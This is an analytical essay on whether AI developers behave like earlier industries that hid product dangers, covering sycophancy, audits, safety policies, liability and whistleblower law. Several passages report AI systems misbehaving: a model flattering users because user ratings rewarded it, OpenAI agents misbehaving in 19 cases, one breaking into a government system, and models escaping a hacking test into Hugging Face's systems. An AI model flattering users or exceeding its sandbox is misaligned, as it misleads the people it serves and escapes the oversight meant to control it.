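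A useful extra signal can lead a model to flatter people even if nobody decides that it should. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the update's sycophancy before launch. The update did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

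OpenAI does not mention revenue, a deadline or a rival in this account. But a company selling subscriptions needs something close to users' approval. New York's garages passed polluting cars because drivers wanted them to, and OpenAI similarly gave its customers something they liked that could hurt them. Unlike the garages' customers, who knew what they were getting, a user who feels encouraged by a chatbot may not realise that it would have encouraged almost anything.

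OpenAI's account is credible on the main facts because they embarrass the company. It is weaker evidence about motives, since OpenAI chose what to include and outsiders cannot compare it with the internal messages. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started, while General Motors took more than a decade to recall its ignition switch, though withdrawing software is far cheaper than recalling cars. OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

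### Shorter tests and staff who left

Journalists have reported more direct signs of hurry. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now had days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could be true, and shorter tests are not always worse. But OpenAI released the sycophancy update that same month, and people had partly noticed the problem that automated tests missed.

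Several people who worked on safety have resigned and criticised their employers. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling future AI systems, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. That claim is better evidence than a general complaint because someone could check it against OpenAI's records.

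Two more researchers left in early 2026, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Mint. Zoe Hitzig warned that OpenAI was optimising its models for engagement at the expense of users' welfare, as Facebook had. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma did not name a decision that the pressure had changed, so outsiders cannot check whether it changed any.

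People who resign in protest are not typical employees, and some join a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. Those who stay have reasons to keep quiet, including valuable shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The number of public complaints before then is therefore a poor guide to how many people had concerns.

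### Counting the safety staff

The same Bloomberg columnist tried to measure how much the companies invest in safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not say how many of their employees worked on it, so in March 2026 the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business information. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people whose work seemed to involve safety. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

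Glass.ai's count was generous in including temporary fellows and outsiders who had been paid for reporting flaws, but it must have missed people who wrote little about their work in their profiles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of every important team's work, and that the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number. xAI did not reply.

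Even if the real total were three times as high, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce. But nobody has established what the right share is, or produced a comparable count for aircraft or drug makers. A headcount also leaves out how much computing power these people get and whether they can stop a launch. At Boeing, it made no difference that some of the staff who represented the FAA knew about the alarming simulator test.

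### Promises that companies can rewrite

Frontier developers have said in published safety policies what they will do before releasing a more dangerous model. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's safeguards without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the promise in October 2024. The new policy described the abilities that would put a model in the fourth level, but not the detailed tests for early warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised.

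Revising a policy can be sensible, because the people who wrote the first version were guessing about models that did not exist. But a company would also revise its policy if an old promise got in the way of a launch. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, expects any frontier developer to modify or ignore a threshold that its model crosses in a way that seems harmless, but to take an obviously dangerous model seriously even if it technically crosses no threshold.

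### METR's review of Anthropic

In a report on the risks from its models, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. There, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate of the speedup at just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

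METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed an early warning threshold, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* recounts. METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report, from February, for drawing a conclusion that its evidence did not adequately support.

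The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. The public report was misleading mainly because its answer was firm where the private version was uncertain. A commercial motive is possible but hard to establish. Investors would probably have welcomed faster research, so Anthropic had some reason to exaggerate it. But a company preparing to sell shares might not want to announce that it had reached one of its own danger signs. Or its staff may just have been cautious about an uncertain number.

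METR published a longer study on the same day in November, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

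METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore cannot check that evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

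Both reasons could be sincere, and outsiders cannot tell which one explains a given deletion. The arrangement is still better than the one Brown & Williamson's lawyers made for the company's research on smoking, because METR could announce that evidence was missing and say whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

METR takes no payment for its reviews, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. In that respect it is more independent than the auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose and paid. But it depends on the developers for access, which they can refuse next time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from it, and METR has published unwelcome conclusions more than once, so there is little sign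 yet that this dependence has made METR lenient.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### Pauses, limited releases and published failures

Developers have also given up time or sales for safety. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

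OpenAI's September pause came after a failure, so it is better evidence that the company will stop once something has gone wrong than that it will delay a launch because something might. The pause was short, though eleven days is a significant delay in a race where each company fears falling behind. A company expecting bad publicity or new regulation would also have had commercial reasons to pause.

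Anthropic acted before a general release. In April 2026, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so that they could secure their own software. It released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay must have cost Anthropic some sales, though announcing that a product is too powerful to sell also helps to advertise it. The danger was more than a marketing claim. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

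The companies also publish some of their own failures. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, Fortune reported. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in software meant to block dangerous chemistry and biology requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Cigarette companies volunteered nothing like this. But developers still decide what to publish and when. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent broke into a government system in June, and the government did not hear of it until September.

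Other developers besides Anthropic have had some outside checking. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR briefly investigated an OpenAI incident that August. The companies agreed to both reviews. A study of only the companies that agree to be reviewed may cover the more careful ones, which is *selection on the outcome* in reverse.

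### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public share sale on 26 October 2026. American companies must tell investors about the risks they face, and Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to them. SpaceX had devoted 38 pages to its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also wrote that some of a model's abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

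Lawyers write these sections to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so they list almost everything that could go wrong. The warnings are not an admission that Anthropic is neglecting safety, but they make it hard for the company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen such harm. They also differ considerably from the cigarette companies' Frank Statement.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that this would lead some investors to value the shares less. But Anthropic told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports.

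A trust with no financial stake elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the nominee. The founders also hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says the trust has limited power to hold the company to its mission. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The filing cannot show how the directors would act in that situation.

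Holding back a model could be expensive for Anthropic. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of those contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate. Because these bills come due whether or not a product is ready, they work much like debt, and Kini and colleagues found that companies with more debt had more recalls. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford some delay, but it could not easily afford to stop selling its best models for long.

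Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if its rivals do too, and that it expects to lose to them if it fails to automate its research. Meta took a similar position on limits for teenagers. A company could take this position whether it sincerely wanted to slow down but feared its rivals or had no intention of slowing down.

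## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who cite cigarettes or the 737 MAX in debates about AI are arguing by analogy. Companies that knew the most about a danger, and stood to lose money by revealing it, have often kept quiet or played it down. AI developers are in a similar position, the argument goes, so governments should expect similar conduct and use the remedies that worked before. The argument can fail if AI developers have different motives from the earlier companies, or if AI is so different a product that the old remedies do not work on it, however its makers behave.

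### What AI developers share with earlier industries

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they might fail, as cigarette companies once did about smoking. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked a group of academics for advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, and the report was their response.

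Their other corporate example, the oil industry, is closer to AI in some ways. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Most of the harm was still in the future, the evidence came from models, and many of the eventual victims were not customers. Much of the worry about AI is similar in these ways. But academic climate forecasts agreed with the oil companies' forecasts, whereas experts still disagree widely about how dangerous AI will become.

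The *information asymmetry* is also smaller than it was with cigarettes, because outsiders can test a chatbot once it is on sale and its developer may not know everything it can do. The cigarette companies' lawyers helped keep a known danger secret, but a developer that has missed a danger is more like General Motors, whose staff had the facts about the ignition switch and did not connect them. The tobacco comparison fits better for models that a company uses internally before release, because outsiders cannot test those.

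AI developers compete to release first, so they resemble the makers of the Pinto and the 737 MAX more than the cigarette makers, who agreed in 1953 not to compete on safety. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI developers to compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Such competition can work, as it did with the chainsaw guard, if customers can tell which product is safer and are themselves the people at risk.

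*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) concentrates on research. AI companies do a large share of the safety research on their own products, and they have become more secretive about it since 2020. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those in ethics, had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. These figures measure contact with the companies rather than bias, because a professor who once had a short job at one counts the same as a professor whose laboratory depends on one. Hiscott does not cite an AI equivalent of the medical reviews that compared company-funded results with independent ones.

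Hiscott also warns against waiting for proof of harm. S. J. Green, who had seen doubt being manufactured as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". But a company would ask for proof whether the danger was real or imaginary, so a regulator can learn little from the request about whether the danger exists.

Lobbying by AI companies is easy to find. Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about four political events between 2023 and 2025 for 27 established patterns of corporate influence, and found 249 examples. The University Network's *Study* reports that one of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and that the researchers compared AI companies with tobacco, drug and oil companies. The count shows that AI companies use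 familiar arguments, but not that they use them more than other industries do. Nor does it show that the arguments are insincere, since some regulation does stifle innovation.

This similarity can also support the opposite policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because officials need technical knowledge even to ask the right questions. It gives this as a reason to be wary of rushing new rules.

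### Why do developers warn about their own products?

Cigarette companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that advanced AI was possibly "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Several people who commented on a draft of the California report thought such openness made AI companies more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the companies' motives are the same.

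The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the people giving them believe them. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answers the charge of "safety theater" by saying that some of his claims can be checked now and others will depend on the future. In June 2026 he said the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Warnings also come from outside the companies. A scientific review by 96 independent experts, which the California report relies on, lists loss of control among AI's risks.

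Others see Anthropic's reputation for safety as marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls it a "veneer of safety" in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says the company has focused on future catastrophes and given too little attention to the harm chatbots can do now.

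A third group thinks the companies want to influence the rules. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has accused Anthropic of using its warnings to manipulate legislators. LeCun worked for a competitor, but his accusation could still be right. Hiscott describes a cynical version of this view, in which companies exaggerate the danger so that regulators will depend on them for guidance.

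*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the fullest account of this kind. In early 2023, European politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Some executives then signed a letter calling for a pause in building new language models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law. The order of events is consistent with a deliberate diversion, but Kayser-Bril has no internal document showing one and offers the motive as a guess. An executive who sincerely wanted everyone to pause would also have had a reason not to pause alone.

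A warning can be sincere, good for sales and useful in a legislature at once, so its wording alone doesn't show why a company issued it. The contrast with tobacco is smaller when AI companies respond to harms they might have to pay for today. In lawsuits over alleged harm to young users, OpenAI and Meta both denied that their products were to blame. Either may be right, but both defended themselves much as other companies do.

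In a letter quoted by City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that governments must step in whether the talk is about "the end of humanity" or "marketing hype". I think the difference matters more than this implies, because if the warnings are mostly hype, strict controls would delay useful products and protect hardly anyone.

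### A useful product that keeps changing

In *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), the British anti-smoking charity ASH says the comparison is helpful for understanding how companies and governments behave, but unhelpful for ranking harms. It reports that cigarettes kill nearly two-thirds of long-term users. Its advice also applies to comparing AI with tobacco.

AI is more like a medicine or a car than a cigarette, because many people get something valuable from it. Smokers would lose little besides enjoyment without cigarettes, but keeping a good drug off the market leads to deaths, as Peltzman argued about the 1962 drug amendments. Holding back an AI model that helps scientists develop drugs could do the same.

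Usefulness also makes a defect harder to define. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The sender may be advertising shoes or trying to steal a password, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. A chainsaw with a guard still cuts wood, but a model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to honest businesses that need them. In Hand's formula, the burden of the precaution would have to include what those businesses lost. Other failures are much clearer. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to attempt suicide would be defective by almost any standard.

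AI models also change within months. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the American government required belts in new cars in 1968. Bommasani and colleagues say society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. The Grimshaw case also took nine years, from the crash to the appeal ruling. A court that took as long over an AI model would be judging a product nobody had used for years, and a careful study of the model's effects could easily come too late as well.

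Fast change can also make repairs faster, as it did when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. But a developer can withdraw a model only if it runs the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer cannot recall them.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so a $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth buying. But the developer cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and skipping the precaution saves it $4 billion on average. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, on a larger scale than any carmaker or drug company presented.

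Some of the harms feared from AI could not be remedied afterward. Money cannot compensate people who have died, and courts might not be working after a large enough disaster. Recalls and damage to a company's reputation would also come too late. Bommasani and colleagues add that people can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt or giving up smoking, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

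Lessons about lawsuits apply poorly to AI catastrophes, and less well than lessons about checking products before release. Lawsuits can still deal with smaller harms, and a company that improves its testing to avoid being sued may also catch larger dangers.

The history of cigarettes and cars cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger from AI that acts against its makers' intentions "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements showed whether it would.

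### The case that ordinary safety practice carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that familiar methods such as audits, standards and liability can mostly handle it. They point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, for example in mining, meatpacking and the steamboat trade. They argue that this stopped once regulation made companies bear the cost of their accidents. They are right about the incentive, but they make regulation sound quicker than it was. Congress took more than 30 years to give steamboats a competent inspection service.

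Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI itself is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, whereas Cruise and Uber were less careful and dropped out. They believe safety was part of the reason. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only a handful of companies, and Cruise fell behind largely because California revoked its permit. The example is stronger evidence for the influence of regulators who can stop a product than for that of customers who prefer a safe one.

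They contrast transport with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Comparing each use separately seems better than asking whether AI as a whole is like tobacco.

Their critics dispute the inference that if AI's effects are slow, they will also be ordinary. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology can break from earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that the argument is not a reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

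The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal can misuse a new model at once, without waiting for businesses to adopt it, but they argue that society has coped with such shocks before. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders learned to run them on their own systems first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was chaotic, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

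Their claim that the danger comes mainly from using AI, and much less from developing it, looks weaker than it did in 2025. The incident that led OpenAI to halt training in September 2026 involved a research model, not a commercial product.

### Rivalry between states

Ford worried about Volkswagen, and Boeing about Airbus, but few officials thought losing the small-car market would decide a war. Some officials do think losing to foreign competitors in AI would, which gives AI companies an argument against regulation that cigarette makers lacked. Birhane and colleagues found companies warning that red tape could harm the national interest.

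Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry will push governments into neglecting safety, because a country that allows careless use of AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. They say AI should be compared with nuclear power, where no such race took place, rather than with nuclear weapons. But they leave out military AI, where the pressure to neglect safety is probably strongest. Accidents can also harm other countries. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe, and an AI system that breaks into computers could break into computers abroad too.

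*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The two technologies differ in several ways. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make bold ideas respectable enough to discuss. It can also show what will fail. For example, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so an AI developer should not assume that secrecy will preserve its lead long enough to leave safety work until the end.

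These are fair points, but Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, so people who found nothing to learn from it were less likely to appear. Some of the works also acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that nobody can test how a different policy in the 1940s would have turned out.

Comparisons can also persuade people without informing them. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared technology companies with tobacco companies in 2021, called the analogy imperfect and said they meant to use the "negative gut reaction" to tobacco, according to *Ah, yes, Big Tobacco all over again* (2021). LawAI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases where the choice of analogy affected internet policy. People also tend to look for the problems their analogy suggests, such as lies if they start from cigarettes or missing inspections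 if they start from aircraft.

### Matching the industries

The table separates the chatbots people use now from the catastrophes that some experts fear. Today's chatbots most resemble social media in how hard harm is to prove and how fast the product changes, and medicines in their benefits. A feared catastrophe has no close match, though it would come after an uncertain delay, like the harm from cigarettes, and do sudden, obvious damage, like an aircraft crash. The entries are rough judgments based on the cases, and individual products vary.

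| | Visibility of harm | Delay | Traceability to the product | Benefit to users | Speed of product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Low at first, clear in later statistics | Decades | Weak for one smoker, strong for a population | Small | Slow |
| Cars | High | Usually none after a crash | Good once investigators find the faulty part | Large | Years |
| Medicines | Low when the harm resembles a common illness | Days to years | Often needs a large trial | Large for the right patients | Years |
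| Aircraft | Very high | None after a crash | Good after an investigation | Large | Years to decades |
| Social media | Low and disputed | Months to years | Weak, except in cases such as blackmail | Real but mixed | Weeks to months |
| AI chatbots today | Mixed, and often private | Minutes to months | Good record of the words, weak proof of their effect | Large for many people | Weeks to months |
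| Feared AI catastrophe | None beforehand, then overwhelming | Unknown | Uncertain, especially for downloaded models | Large until it happens | Months |

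## What the record is used to argue for in AI law and company governance

People who accept the comparison between AI and older industries still disagree about which remedy to adopt. Each of the main proposals addresses a kind of failure seen with cigarettes, cars, medicines or aircraft, and several had become law in some form by December 2026.

### Making developers pay

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, whose law governs many of America's biggest companies, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that shareholders often keep their profits from products whose makers never repair the damage. He points to tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. The Sacklers, for example, took billions of dollars out of Purdue before the largest opioid claims reached it. Strine expects AI companies to leave victims unpaid in similar ways unless the law stops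 them.

Strine would begin with strict liability. Someone hit by a driverless car cannot be expected to prove that its software acted unreasonably, and a company should not be excused because it did not understand its own AI. Courts might later allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI is safer than human judgement alone, does not use improper factors such as race, and stays under human direction.

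Strine also wants courts to hold a subsidiary's owners liable for harm it can't pay for. Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in assets runs a system that does $500 million of harm, and its parent company is worth $50 billion. Limited liability normally protects the parent, so the victims recover 2% of their losses. Strine would pass the claim up the chain of owners until it reached a company with human directors and enough money to pay. If there were none, individual investors would owe the rest. This would stop a developer from avoiding liability by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. But collecting from the millions of people who own a listed company, many of them through pension funds, would be slow and unpopular.

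The European Union has adopted the strict liability part of this idea in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software now counts as a product, even if customers use it over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, which suits products that change after people start using them.

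*Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains how the directive deals with *information asymmetry*. A person with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Such a rule would have made it riskier for Brown & Williamson's lawyers to hide research on smoking. The rule does less about research a company decides not to do. People normally have up to ten years to claim after a product goes on sale, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, but even the longer limit would be too short for many smokers.

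The directive has other gaps. Businesses cannot claim under it, and it excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity. It also excludes information such as e-books, so a chatbot company might argue that bad advice is information rather than a software defect. National laws are late too. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had passed its law by June, and that other countries' drafts differed. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

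In America the argument is about whether liability is enough. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs his science council, thinks that lawsuits and customers already discipline developers and that an approval process would be worse. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has chosen a strict version of the liability Sacks prefers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants both liability and regulation. But in the passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would hold companies responsible "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". That is *negligence*, which requires the victim to prove what went wrong inside the company. Neither strict liability nor negligence deals with a disaster that costs more than the developer owns.

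### Disclosure and protection for whistleblowers

Philip Morris stopped two of its researchers from publishing signs that nicotine was addictive. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to make it harder for AI companies to silence employees in this way. Large frontier developers may not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. Developers must also publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

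A company can easily publish a poor safety policy. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

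Whistleblower protection helps only if someone recognises the danger. It might have helped at Boeing, where several employees who represented the FAA knew about the alarming simulator test. It would have made little difference with GM's engineers or Ford's Dennis Gioia, who did not think they were looking at a safety defect. A law that required companies to look for dangers would address these cases better. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports to what California and New York already require.

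A serious incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules. OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. It also mentions recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. The article's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", which suggests doubt that the European rules settle the matter either.

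### Who audits the developers?

Gujarat's pollution auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. AI developers still choose which outsiders examine their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also set the terms, usually in confidential contracts. Assessors often get only days to test a model and rarely see its training data or internal workings. An assessor who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the developer's next model.

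Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI. Each finding would expire once the developer had changed the system enough to make the finding unreliable.

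How to pay auditors is the least settled part of the plan. Audit firms that compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up approving whatever they see. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but say the evidence is too thin to recommend one. Insurers have good reason to measure risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. But policies usually cap the payout, and an insurer that will pay at most $1 billion has little reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. A central fund avoids this problem, and the Gujarat experiment supports using one. However, auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke against a legal limit, and AI has few such limits.

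Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits. They do suggest creating a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, and giving it the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Anthropic published a plan of its own in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, each large developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. This addresses how evaluators are chosen, but it doesn't clearly address their fee, which is itself a financial tie. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts of their reform depended on each other, so adopting half of it might achieve much less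 than half the benefit.

Government inspectors are another option. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The main difficulty is hiring enough people who understand the product, as the FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX shows.

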